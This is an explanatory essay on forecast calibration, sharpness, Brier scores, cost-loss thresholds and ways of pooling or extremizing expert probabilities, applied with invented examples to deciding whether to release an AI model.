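# Sharp or cautious forecasters: turning many AI risk judgments into one release decision

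## Forecasts, pooled judgments and a single release decision

A go/no-go decision is a choice between releasing a system and holding it back. Nobody can know beforehand whether releasing a new AI model will cause serious harm, so the company asks several people how likely they think harm is. They seldom agree, and the company still has to decide whether to release the model.

Suppose a company asks a panel of five for the probability that a release will lead to some clearly defined serious harm within a year, and the answers are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 20%. The panel must use these numbers to decide whether to release the system or hold it back. It could release a system that then causes the harm (a miss) or hold back a system that would not have caused it (a false alarm). A miss may be many times worse than a false alarm, so most people want such a panel to be cautious. They disagree about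 whether the caution should go into the members' estimates, the method of combining them, or the rule that turns the final number into a decision.

### What makes a probability forecast good

Much of the vocabulary comes from meteorology, where forecasters have long checked their probabilities against the weather. No comparable record exists for AI, so to illustrate it, suppose that companies released 1,000 comparable models and 10 of them caused serious harm. The base rate, which is how often an event happens across comparable cases, would then be 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

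*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecast as calibrated if the event happens in 100·p percent of the cases that received the probability p. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 models a 40% chance of being harmful, about eight of them turn out to be harmful.

Sharpness is how far forecasts sit from the base rate and towards 0 or 1. It depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before the outcomes are known. A forecaster who gives 40% to 20 of the 1,000 models and 0.2% to the other 980 is sharp, while one who gives 1% to all 1,000 has no sharpness, no matter how well that 1% matches the record.

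Resolution is how well forecasts separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. If eight of the 20 models at 40% prove harmful, and only two of the remaining 980 do, the forecaster has split a set of models with a 1% base rate of harm into one group with a rate of 40% and another with a rate of 0.2%. If the forecaster had picked the 20 at random, harm would on average be equally common in both groups. The forecasts would be just as sharp but would have no resolution.

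The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with harm coded as 1 and no harm as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 if the model proves harmless and 0.9801 if it proves harmful. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 2% and reports 10% raises their expected score from 0.0196 to 0.0260.

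A mean Brier score also splits into the qualities just defined. In the version that Dimitriadis and colleagues use,

mean score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty,

where uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate (they call resolution "discrimination"). On the invented record that is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The forecaster who correctly picked out the risky 20 has almost no miscalibration and a resolution of 0.0031, so the score falls to 0.0068. The figure 0.0031 is also the variance of that forecaster's probabilities, in other words a measure of their sharpness, and this is no accident. Among calibrated forecasts, as *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) sets out, minimising loss is the same thing as maximising sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*,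 had put the principle as "the sharper the better, subject to calibration".

The forecaster who picked 20 models at random scores about 0.0130, worse than someone who forecasts the base rate every time. So "decisive forecaster" is used here as a neutral term for a person whose forecasts are sharp, whether or not they are calibrated. A hedged forecaster's forecasts stay near the base rate or near 50%.

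### From a probability to a decision

To turn a probability into a decision, meteorologists use the cost-loss model, which needs only two more quantities. For an AI release, these are C, the cost of holding the system whether or not it would have caused harm, and L, the loss if it is released and does cause harm. Holding the system averts that loss. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) sets out the four possible outcomes for weather warnings, which apply directly to release decisions.

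| | Release would cause harm | Release would cause no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | C | C (false alarm) |
| Release | L (miss) | 0 |

If p is the probability of harm, holding the system back causes a certain loss of C, and releasing it causes an average loss of pL. Holding causes the smaller loss when p > C/L. This ratio is the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which the panel holds the system back. With C = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 2%. A panel can therefore be 97% sure that a model is harmless and still be right to hold it, without anyone having exaggerated the risk.

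Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply the same rule to a regional governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. They count human suffering as part of L and acknowledge that the model works only if someone can, in principle, put a number on it. For an AI release, that number is probably the most contestable input. If L is 500 rather than 50, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and only one of the five panel members, the one who answered 0.1%, would still release.

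Run over the invented record with a 2% threshold, the rule gives very different bills to different forecasters.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Models held | Misses | Total cost | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and calibrated | 40% for 20 models, 0.2% for 980 | 20 | 2 | 120 | 0.0068 |
| Sharp, picks the 20 at random | 40% for 20 models, 0.2% for 980 | 20 | 9.8 on average | 510 | 0.0130 |
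| Always at the base rate | 1% for all | 0 | 10 | 500 | 0.0099 |
| As in the top row, but a tenth of the way to 50% | 41% for 20 models, 5.2% for 980 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.0092 |

An oracle that foresaw every harm would hold back the ten dangerous models and incur a total penalty of 10. Palmer and Richardson measure the value of forecasts on a scale where the best fixed policy based on the base rate alone scores 0 and the oracle scores 1. The sharp and calibrated forecaster scores 0.78.

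The bottom row has a better Brier score than the row above it but costs twice as much. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that the Brier score averages performance over every possible threshold from 0 to 1, whereas a release panel acts at only one. They found a real example of a better Brier score accompanying less useful forecasts in the prediction of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated but separated flare days from quiet days poorly, while Trinity College Dublin's separated them better but were badly calibrated. The Korean forecasts had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, but the Dublin forecasts were more useful to anyone whose threshold for acting was anywhere up to about 30%.

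Stephenson shows that when the base rate lies below C/L, a panel without any skill should always release. Warnings beat that policy only if judges flag harmful cases often enough relative to harmless ones. With a base rate of 1% and a threshold of 2%, they must flag harmful models at slightly more than twice the rate at which they flag harmless ones. The sharp and calibrated forecaster flags harmful models at 66 times the rate of harmless ones. If one release in 10,000 is harmful and the costs stay the same, the required ratio rises to about 204, and even that forecaster's warnings would cost more than they save.

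The rule minimises average cost, but a company may care about something else, such as how bad a run of decisions could get. Stephenson also looked at this, using the total loss that a run exceeds only with some small probability. In his example, a hazard with a base rate of 1 in 30 and a C/L of one tenth, average loss was lowest when warnings went out in 8% of the harmless cases, but the loss in bad runs was lowest at 23%. A company that fears the worst case therefore has reason to hold releases more often than C/L implies. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that when false alarms make people stop complying with warnings, the best threshold can lie above C/L, which is a reason to hold less often.

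### Staying put, drifting to the middle and leaning towards danger

People use the word caution for at least three habits of forecasting, and these can lead to opposite decisions.

In the table, the base-rate forecaster releases all ten harmful models, because 1% is always below the 2% threshold. A forecaster who stays near the base rate unless the evidence is overwhelming can still look modest and score respectably over a long record. Moving partway back to the base rate changes the decision mainly when the evidence supports a risk just above the threshold. If the evidence supports 3%, moving just over halfway back to 1% turns a hold into a release, whereas a judge whose evidence supports 40% would have to move nearly all the way back before the reported figure fell below 2%.

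Staying near 50% is a different habit, and often unintended. According to *Cognitive uncertainty*, people surveyed about stock returns and inflation overestimate the probability of unlikely events and underestimate that of likely ones. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) studied a suspicious cluster of 50s in surveys about unlikely events such as dying from breast cancer. The cluster vanished when respondents got a scale with explicit options. Fischhoff and De Bruin concluded that some people had written 50 to express "fifty–fifty", meaning that they had no idea.

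When a harm is rare, drifting towards 50% looks prudent because it raises the reported risk. In the bottom row of the table, a judge who moves a tenth of the way from 0.2% to 50% reports 5.2%, which is enough to make the panel hold every harmless model along with the harmful ones. The same drift would lower the reported risk of a likely harm, from 80% to 77%, so the apparent prudence doesn't come from foresight. Two judges who know nothing about a particular model can also send the panel in opposite directions, if one expresses that ignorance as 1% and the other as 50%.

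In a precautionary shift, a forecaster deliberately reports a risk as higher than they believe it to be, because a miss would be so harmful. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) guide to checking forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, accepts that such overforecasting of a rare event may be justified when misses have serious consequences, and gives fog at airports as an example. It adds that scores based on squared errors, such as the Brier score, will penalize these forecasts heavily.

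If everyone knows the size of the shift, it is equivalent to a lower threshold. Suppose a judge triples the odds of harm, p/(1−p), in every report. With the threshold still at 2%, the panel will make the same decisions as it would with honest reports and a threshold of about 0.7%. This equivalence fails when the person setting the threshold does not know about the tripling.

### One number from five

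Forecasters often combine judgments using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale 50% is 0, 1% is −4.6 and 0.1% is −6.9. The scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add up, so log-odds serve as what *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls "units of the strength of Bayesian evidence". Suppose two judges start from a base rate of 1%, and each then sees a test result that triples the odds of harm, adding 1.1 to the log-odds. Each reports about 3%. If they saw two independent results, someone who knew both would add 1.1 twice and get about 8%. If they saw the same result, the combined estimate is still about 3%.

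Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one, most often by taking the simple average. For the panel of five, the simple average is 4.9%, which means holding the release, but averaging their log-odds and converting the result back to a probability gives 1.3%, which means going ahead.

With the same five opinions and the same threshold, the release decision therefore depends on how the opinions are combined, and people who think about such panels have taken three positions on where caution belongs. Some want each judge to report an honest forecast, as sharp as calibration allows, and the organisation to put all its caution into the decision threshold. Others want to extremize the pooled forecast, moving it further from 50% or from the base rate, before applying caution separately, because a simple average is "on average, not extreme enough", as *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event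 Forecasts* (2017) puts it. A third group wants caution in the risk judgment itself, so that judges lean towards danger until the developer has shown otherwise, for example with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. One dispute is whether the judges of AI risk hold separate evidence, like the two judges who should jointly arrive at 8%, or have read the same test results and share the same errors. If they share errors, pushing their average further out only makes them more confident in a mistake. Another dispute is whether scoring can identify good forecasters of rare disasters. On the invented record, always answering 1% scores 0.0099 and always answering 0% scores 0.0100, and WMO warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill.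 The last dispute is whether a forecaster's caution has its intended effect on the decision. A judge may triple the odds to be safe. A manager who suspects this may divide them by three, while one who doesn't know may lower the threshold for the same reason and so count the caution twice.

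## The case for sharp forecasts with caution kept in the decision threshold

Most defenders of this view are forecast verification researchers, who check weather forecasts against the actual weather, and decision analysts, who study how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. They give the forecaster and the decision maker separate jobs. The forecaster estimates how likely the harm is, as sharply as the evidence allows and with no safety margin. The decision maker, who answers for the outcome, then chooses the decision threshold and can set it as low as they like.

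### Why calibration comes first

Gneiting and colleagues proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means that forecasters must first be calibrated and are then compared on sharpness. Neither property is worth much alone. Sharp forecasts can be random guesses, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that calibration is easy to achieve if the forecasts don't have to be informative.

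The order matters because people act on the number. If nine in every hundred models that a forecaster gives a 9% chance of being harmful turn out to be harmful, a company can sensibly compare that 9% with a threshold of 2% or 20%. It can't if the real figure could be 1% or 40%, however sharp the forecasts are.

Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation to show how much a calibration check can miss. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number from a bell curve whose centre moved from round to round, and four simulated forecasters each gave a probability distribution for that number. The first knew the centre. The second ignored it and always gave the long-run distribution, which is like always answering with the base rate. The other two knew the centre but distorted their forecasts in different ways. All four passed the standard check, and their 90% ranges contained the number between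 89.5% and 90.7% of the time. But the first forecaster's ranges were on average 3.29 units wide, and the second's were 4.65. Every user would prefer the narrower ranges, whatever they stood to lose from a wrong decision.

Gneiting and colleagues only conjectured the idea behind the rule, that the sharpest calibrated forecast is the ideal one. They also constructed forecasts that passed a weak calibration check while being sharper than the truth warranted, so with a poor check the rule rewards overconfidence. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) added the words "on the basis of the available information set" when they restated the rule in *Probabilistic Forecasting*. A judge who has read only a summary of a model's test results should not try to be as sharp as the person who ran the tests.

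### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

For yes-or-no events, the connection between sharpness and calibration is exact. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that now carries his name, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, where reliability is another name for miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster uses only a few distinct probabilities over N cases. Call the k-th of them p_k, the number of cases that received it n_k, the fraction of those cases in which the event happened f_k, and the base rate b. Then, as Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes the three terms,

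reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − f_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b).

"Reliability" is a confusing name for a penalty that is zero when the forecaster is calibrated. In a guide to these terms, Zhu and Ebert describe uncertainty as a measure of how difficult the situations are to predict, which does not depend on the quality of the forecasts.

Siegert found a simpler way to read the formula. Replacing each forecast p_k with its corresponding f_k makes the forecasts calibrated. The reliability term is how much this correction improves the score, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of the base rate.

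The forecaster who gave 40% to 20 models picked at random scores 0.0130, made up of 0.0099 for uncertainty and 0.0031 for reliability, with nothing subtracted for resolution. Correcting the forecasts turns both the 40% and the 0.2% into 1%, so the forecaster now gives the base rate for every model. A forecaster who could identify risky models but exaggerated the danger would still have useful forecasts after the same correction. Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. This is a large part of why verification researchers strongly prefer sharp forecasters to hedged ones.

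### How meteorologists came to separate the forecast from the decision

The cost-loss model is older than the Brier score. According to Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Anders Ångström and E. G. Bilham both derived something like it in 1922 for yes-or-no forecasts of bad weather. J. C. Thompson proposed the modern version in 1950 and based it on "the principle of calculated risk". In the same year, Irving Gringorten derived an equivalent model while arguing that forecasters and decision makers should have separate roles, and that probabilities would make this separation possible.

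Thompson (1972) later surveyed American farms and businesses about their losses from bad weather for *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, a study for NASA, and estimated that better forecasting could save them $739 million a year. Of this, $322 million required no advance in meteorology, only forecasts that stated their uncertainty and users who acted on it. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, had also concluded that forecasters could make their work more valuable by communicating it better, without becoming more skilful.

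In 1977 Murphy connected the model to forecast scoring by defining a measure of forecast quality based on economic value, which Wilks believes was the first of its kind. Hardly anyone seems to have used it until Wilks and David Richardson, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, rediscovered the approach more than 20 years later.

In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson addresses the complaint that probabilities are no use to people who have to make yes-or-no decisions. He argues that all users should receive the same calibrated probability, and each should act when it exceeds their own cost-loss ratio (C/L). The ratios he collected from earlier studies are 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If the chance of harmful weather is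 5% for both, a raisin grower should protect the crop and a gritting crew should stay in the depot. A forecaster who reported 15% out of caution would not change the grower's decision, but would send the crew out when it should have stayed in.

Wilks describes a forecaster who gives a verdict instead of a probability as "usurping the role of the decision makers", and uses an invented record to show the effect. Bad weather occurs on 30% of occasions, and the forecaster issues a warning whenever its probability is at least 50%. For one user, protection costs 1 and unprotected bad weather costs 10. On Wilks's figures, over 1,000 occasions this user would pay 1,180 by following the warnings, 1,000 by ignoring them and always taking protection, and 710 by acting on the underlying probabilities. The warnings are worse than useless to this user because the forecaster has in effect chosen a threshold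 of 50% for someone who needed one of 10%.

If a panel reports only "safe" or "unsafe", its readers can't tell how likely harm is. The company and a regulator both need that probability, even though they could reasonably make opposite decisions about the same release. The company may count only its own liability in L, while the regulator also counts damage to people who never used the model.

### A thousand releases

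Few people could pick out 20 models of which eight prove harmful, but sharp forecasts can help even when the forecaster is much less skilled. In the same example of 1,000 releases, 10 of them harmful, with C = 1, L = 50 and a threshold of 2%, a hedged forecaster gives every model a 1% chance of causing harm. A sharp, calibrated forecaster gives 9% to 100 models, nine of which would cause harm, and about 0.11% to the other 900, one of which would.

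With the hedged forecasts, the company again releases everything and pays 500. With the sharp forecasts, it holds 100 models at a cost of 100 and has one miss, for a total of 150. It saves 350 even though 91 of the 100 models it holds would have done no harm. The Brier scores differ only slightly, at 0.0092 for the sharp forecaster and 0.0099 for the hedged one, despite this large difference in cost.

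The table below also shows what happens when someone alters the sharp forecasts before the company applies its threshold. It also gives the cost of using the same numbers at a second company, where a miss costs 500.

| Forecasts | Cost if L = 50 (threshold 2%) | Cost if L = 500 (threshold 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for all 1,000 | 500 (releases all) | 1,000 (holds all) |
| 9% for 100 models, 0.11% for 900 | 150 (holds 100) | 600 (holds 100) |
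| The sharp forecasts divided by 5 | 500 (releases all) | 600 (holds 100) |
| The sharp forecasts multiplied by 5 | 150 (holds 100) | 1,000 (holds all) |
| The sharp forecasts multiplied by 20, up to a maximum of 100% | 1,000 (holds all) | 1,000 (holds all) |

Dividing by 5 represents a forecaster who is overconfident that models are safe. The 9% becomes 1.8%, just under the first company's threshold, so the company releases nine additional harmful models. The forecaster can still tell risky models from safe ones as well as before, but the company's total cost is the same as if the forecaster couldn't tell them apart at all. Overconfidence does no damage if it leaves each forecast on the same side of the threshold. A forecaster who gave the two groups 45% and 0.02% would be badly calibrated for both, but the first company's total cost would still be 150.

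If the company knows about the error, it can multiply the forecasts by 5 and get back to 150. Multiplying doesn't fix the hedged forecaster's numbers, because all 1,000 models still end up with the same forecast. The first company can only raise 1% to 5% and hold every model, or leave it at 1% and release them all.

Multiplying forecasts by 5, a moderate precautionary shift, has no effect on the first company because it raises 0.11% to only 0.56%, still below the 2% threshold. Multiplying by 20 raises it to 2.2%, so the company holds back every model, and its losses are twice what they would have been if it had released everything without consulting forecasters.

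Whether it is safer for forecasters to err high or low depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 2%, erring moderately high is safer, because forecasters can overstate the risk up to 18-fold without raising the company's costs, but understating it by more than 4.5-fold raises them a lot. The second company's threshold of 0.2% is less than twice the lower forecast, so multiplying the forecasts by 5 makes it hold all 1,000 models and adds 400 to its costs, while dividing them by 5 changes nothing. A forecaster who is supposed to leave the threshold to others may not even know what it is, and so may not know which error is safer.

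No alteration beats the honest forecasts in either column. This is true of calibrated forecasts generally, because holding a model when its real risk is below C/L costs more on average than it saves. Shifting forecasts upwards helps only if they were too low to begin with, and the forecaster could make and defend that correction as part of an honest estimate.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It can match what the forecaster believes (consistency), match what happens (quality), or help people make better decisions (value). A precautionary shift gives up consistency in the hope of gaining value, but in the example it adds no value.

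The decision analysts Nichols and Zeckhauser made much the same complaint about health regulation in *The Perils of Prudence*. They described agencies that faced two sets of assumptions, one implying 1 case of cancer per 100,000 people and the other implying 10. They wrote that most agencies would use the higher figure even if it was much less likely to be accurate. If the lower figure has a 90% chance of being right and the higher one 10%, the expected risk is 1.9 cases per 100,000, but the agency reports 10. This overstates the risk about fivefold, and a reader who sees only the 10 can't tell how much of it is evidence and how much is prudence. The habit also distorts comparisons between hazards, because less-studied hazards have a wider range of plausible figures and so are exaggerated more.

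The Mercatus Center (2012), a free-market research centre, called it a long-standing maxim that risk assessment and risk management should stay separate, and complained that US federal regulators had mixed the two. It was concerned about undisclosed policy choices in apparently scientific estimates. A 0.2% threshold is also a policy choice, but anyone can see it and argue with it.

### When nobody can agree on C and L

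For a catastrophe, people may disagree about L by a factor of a hundred, or deny that any finite number would do.

Sharp forecasts leave people with different values less to disagree about. With C at 1, the company in the example should hold the 100 models at 9% and release the other 900 for any L between about 11 and 900. Two directors who differ 80-fold over how bad the harm would be can therefore agree on all 1,000 decisions. If they have only a forecast of 1% for each model, they disagree whenever one puts L below 100 and the other puts it above.

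Richardson also shows that the decision maker doesn't need to express C and L in money, or even know the exact consequences. They assign a value of 1 to the best outcome, a release that does no harm, and 0 to the worst, a release that causes the harm. They then say what chance of the worst outcome would make them indifferent between releasing the model and holding it. If the answer is 0.5%, that is the threshold. Risk-averse people will give a figure lower than C/L, but the forecast stays the same. This method does not settle whose preferences should count, and a board and the public may well give different answers.

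The University of Utah's course notes *Meteorology 5540* describe a related worry, that a user who accepts a small chance of catastrophe because it does not exceed C/L could still be ruined. Thompson's study included a "mini-max" strategy for such users, businesses with too little capital to survive a run of losses. They aim to minimise their largest loss, even though this costs more on average. This strategy also changes the decision rule while using the same forecasts.

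Richardson's more general version of the model also allows for the possibility that holding an AI model may not avert the whole loss, for instance because a competitor releases something similar. The threshold then depends on the part of the loss that holding prevents. If holding prevents only half of a loss of 50, the threshold rises from 2% to 4%. A panel that builds caution into its forecasts has no obvious way to make this adjustment.

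If L were truly unbounded, C/L would be zero and the company should hold every model with any chance of causing the harm. Any forecast above zero would lead to the same decision, so inflating the forecasts would make no difference. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong forms of precaution fail because doing nothing also carries risks, so a rule against creating any risk forbids every option. If holding a model could also lead to a catastrophe, perhaps because the model would have helped to prevent one, then C is unbounded too and the ratio has no meaning. Anyone who wants to reach a decision therefore has to treat both C and L as finite.

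The hard cases lie just short of this. If a disaster is a million times worse than holding a model back, the threshold is one in a million, and even the 0.11% forecasts are more than 1,000 times the threshold. The decision model still produces an answer, but a company that wanted to release anything would need someone who could tell a risk of one in 500,000 from one in two million. Nobody has shown that people can do this for AI systems.

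### Forecasts without a track record

The rule to be sharp subject to calibration also presupposes some way of checking the calibration. Weather forecasters had this problem when the US Weather Bureau began to issue rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. Wilks describes how Edward Epstein, the meteorologist who had supervised Murphy's doctorate, dealt with it. Epstein treated the forecaster's stated probability p as though it rested on m earlier cases. After n real forecasts at that probability, with r occurrences of rain, the best estimate becomes

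(m·p + r)/(m + n).

For the new rain forecasts, Epstein thought that m was about 10. He would have been almost certain that a forecast of 50% corresponded to a real frequency between 5% and 95%, but much less sure where in that range it lay. But by 1980, half a year of American rain forecasts provided about 12,000 cases, and users could treat the stated probabilities as roughly equal to the real frequencies.

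The formula is not very reassuring when applied to AI releases. If m is 10 and one of the first 20 models that a forecaster put at 0.11% turns out to be harmful, the estimate for that group would rise to 3.4%, which is enough to make the first company hold all the rest. AI companies will not have 12,000 comparable releases to learn from, and the models change from one release to the next.

Murphy's decomposition doesn't help when the record is short. If a panel gives each of a dozen models a different probability, each observed frequency f_k rests on one case, so it is either 0 or 1. Replacing the forecasts with these frequencies matches every outcome perfectly, so the panel appears to have the highest possible resolution, however it chose its probabilities. Siegert mentions other ways of correcting forecasts that reduce this overfitting, but the record would still have too few outcomes.

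Defenders of the view can fairly reply that an honest forecast should already include doubts about the forecaster's own methods. Suppose a judge's tests imply a risk of 0.11%, but the judge sees a 10% chance that the tests don't work on this new kind of system, in which case the risk would be 5%. The honest figure is then about 0.6%. The increase reflects the judge's actual doubt about the tests, with nothing added for caution. The same conclusion follows from Epstein's formula, in which the best estimate before any outcomes arrive is p. The lack of a record is therefore a reason to revise quickly, but not by itself a reason to report a higher number. A judge who suspects that untested forecasters usually understate danger should include that suspicion in the estimate too.

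The reply is a good defense of honest reporting and the separate threshold, but a weaker one of sharpness. Without outcomes, nobody can tell a judge whose 0.11% reflects real knowledge from one who is merely confident, and a company that prefers sharp forecasters may hire the confident one. Outcomes are also harder to observe for AI releases than for rain. A farmer who covers the crop still sees whether it rained, but a company that holds back a model never sees whether it would have caused harm. The company therefore can't check the 9% forecasts, which account for most of the savings in the example, without releasing some of the models it most wants to hold.

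## The case for making the pooled forecast more extreme

Even if every member of a release panel honestly reports a probability that is calibrated given what they know, the average of those probabilities will tend not to be extreme enough. Many statisticians who study how to combine forecasts therefore want to extremize the pooled figure before the company compares it with the threshold.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

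An example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis by the computer scientist Eric Neyman, shows how averaging can make a pooled forecast too cautious. Two experts forecast whether a coin will come up heads tomorrow. The coin may be weighted, and before any flips, every chance of heads from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Each expert has seen one flip come up heads, so each forecasts a 2/3 chance. If they saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw separate flips, it should be 3/4, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. Averaging gives 2/3 in both cases.

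If the experts see separate flips and repeat the exercise with many such coins, each expert will be perfectly calibrated but their average won't be. The average will be 2/3 in about a third of the rounds, and in those rounds the coin will come up heads 3/4 of the time. The average will be 1/3 equally often, and then the coin will come up heads 1/4 of the time.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved this in general. If two or more calibrated forecasts sometimes differ, any weighted average of them is uncalibrated and, on average, too close to the base rate. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extended the proof to forecasts of any quantity, such as economic growth, and explained it through variance. The more information a calibrated forecaster uses, the more their forecasts vary from case to case. A pooled forecast that used everyone's information would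 therefore vary at least as much as the best-informed judge's forecasts, but averaging makes forecasts vary less. In the coin example, each expert's forecasts have a variance of 0.028 and their average has a variance of 0.019, while the forecasts of someone who saw both flips would have a variance of 0.042.

This often reduces accuracy only slightly. One expert alone would get a mean Brier score of 0.222, the average of the two would get 0.213, and someone who saw both flips would get 0.208. Averaging achieves about two thirds of the possible gain, and moving the average forecast from 2/3 to 3/4 achieves the rest. The theorem doesn't imply that a particular panel's average is too close to the base rate. It also assumes that the judges are calibrated, and if they exaggerate, their average may already be too extreme.

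Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons why averaged forecasts are too close to 50%. The first is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. A judge who ought to say 1% can overstate the risk by many percentage points but can't understate it by more than one. Suppose two such judges get the odds wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions, and say 0.1% and 9.2%. Their average is 4.6%, whereas averaging their log-odds would cancel the errors and give 1%.

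The other reason is that sensible judges keep their forecasts closer to 50% to allow for evidence they haven't seen. Each judge is right to do this, but it makes the pooled forecast too cautious, because other judges have some of the missing evidence. If all of them say 60% and have used different information, averaging their log-odds still gives 60%, though Baron and colleagues wrote that someone who knew all of the information "would have a right to much higher confidence".

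*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) builds a model around this idea. The model assumes a large pool of tiny pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against it, and the event happens if the evidence for it outweighs the rest. Each judge sees part of the pool and reports the probability that follows from that part, so judges disagree only because they have seen or used different evidence. Older models treated disagreement as random error around a true probability, and averaging would be the obvious remedy for that kind of error.

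How far to push the average then depends on how much the judges' evidence overlaps. If two judges have seen the same tenth of the pool and both say 60%, the combined forecast should be 60%. If they have seen separate tenths, it should be about 70%, and with five such judges it should be about 96%.

You can't tell from the reports alone which case applies. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two experts each see a flip of it come up heads, so each reports a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed one. The right pooled answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different ones. With Neyman's coin, two reports of 2/3 led to 3/4.

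### One factor, and the evidence from forecasting tournaments

In practice, nobody can list every piece of evidence that each judge has used. The usual shortcut is to represent all the overlap with a single factor, a. If p_i is the probability given by judge i, the pooled forecast p̂ comes from

log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) = a × the mean of log(p_i/(1 − p_i)).

With a = 1 this is a plain average of log-odds, and a larger a pushes the result towards 0 or 1. If n judges all start from 50% and their pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, then a = n is correct, because the log-odds add up. So a can be read as roughly the number of independent judges the panel is equivalent to. It is 2 for the basket of coins but only about 1.6 for Neyman's coin, because both flips of that coin depend on the same unknown weighting.

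Most of the evidence for the formula comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Forecasters made over a million forecasts about more than 500 geopolitical events and received Brier scores for them (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) fitted the single factor to forecasts from over 1,300 of the participants. Their formula predicted the events better than several widely used ways of combining forecasts. Neyman reports that a factor of 2 did well on these data and describes averaging log-odds and then extremizing as a state-of-the-art method.

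Another result from the same project supports the explanation behind the formula. Tetlock and Gardner (2015) found that extremizing did little for teams of superforecasters, the project's most accurate participants, who were good at sharing information. Once teammates have seen each other's evidence, their forecasts already reflect it, so making the average more extreme would count it twice. Extremizing may likewise do little for a release panel that has spent a week discussing the same test results.

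*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the further concern that the factor is one more number someone has to choose. Researchers who already know the outcomes can pick the factor that would have worked best. A release panel doesn't know the outcomes, so it has to borrow a factor from geopolitical forecasting, where the judges, questions and overlap in evidence were all different.

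### Away from 50% or away from the base rate

On the log-odds scale, 50% is zero, so multiplying by a moves every forecast away from 50%. For rare harms, this can produce the wrong decision. Suppose five judges all say 3%, the decision threshold is 2%, and the panel uses a = 2.5. The formula turns 3% into about 0.017%, so the company releases the model.

But if the base rate is 1%, separate evidence should take the combined figure above 3%, just as it took two such judges to 8%. To get this result, the panel measures the judges' movement from the base rate b and multiplies that instead:

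log-odds of p̂ = log-odds of b + a × (mean log-odds − log-odds of b).

The same five reports and the same factor now give about 14%, so the company holds back the model. The table shows how much the result depends on the reference point.

| Reference point | Five reports of 3% become (a = 2.5) | Decision at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84% | Hold |
| 1% | 14% | Hold |
| 3% | 3% | Hold |
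| 5% | 1.4% | Release |
| 50% | 0.017% | Release |

The 84% in the top row follows from the assumptions, although it looks absurd. A judge who starts at 0.1% and ends at 3% must have seen evidence that multiplies the odds of harm by about 31. Using a factor of 2.5 assumes that the panel has two and a half independent sets of evidence that strong, which together multiply the odds by about 5,300.

Satopää and Ungar make the same point about rain. In a region where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% should move up. The usual practice of moving a forecast towards the nearer end of the scale would lower it. They therefore define extremizing as moving away from the base rate. Kenneth Lichtendahl and three co-authors adopt a similar definition in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, and note that the best-known earlier methods either assumed a base rate of 50% or left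 it out.

Extremizing from the base rate and extremizing from 50% move the pooled forecast in opposite directions only when it lies between the two. For many geopolitical questions, this may happen too rarely to spoil the results. But when a harm is rare, nearly every warning falls in this range, since a judge can think a model is 20 times as dangerous as usual and still put the risk well below 50%. A panel that extremizes from 50% would therefore push almost all of its warnings toward zero, making models look safer than its judges thought they were.

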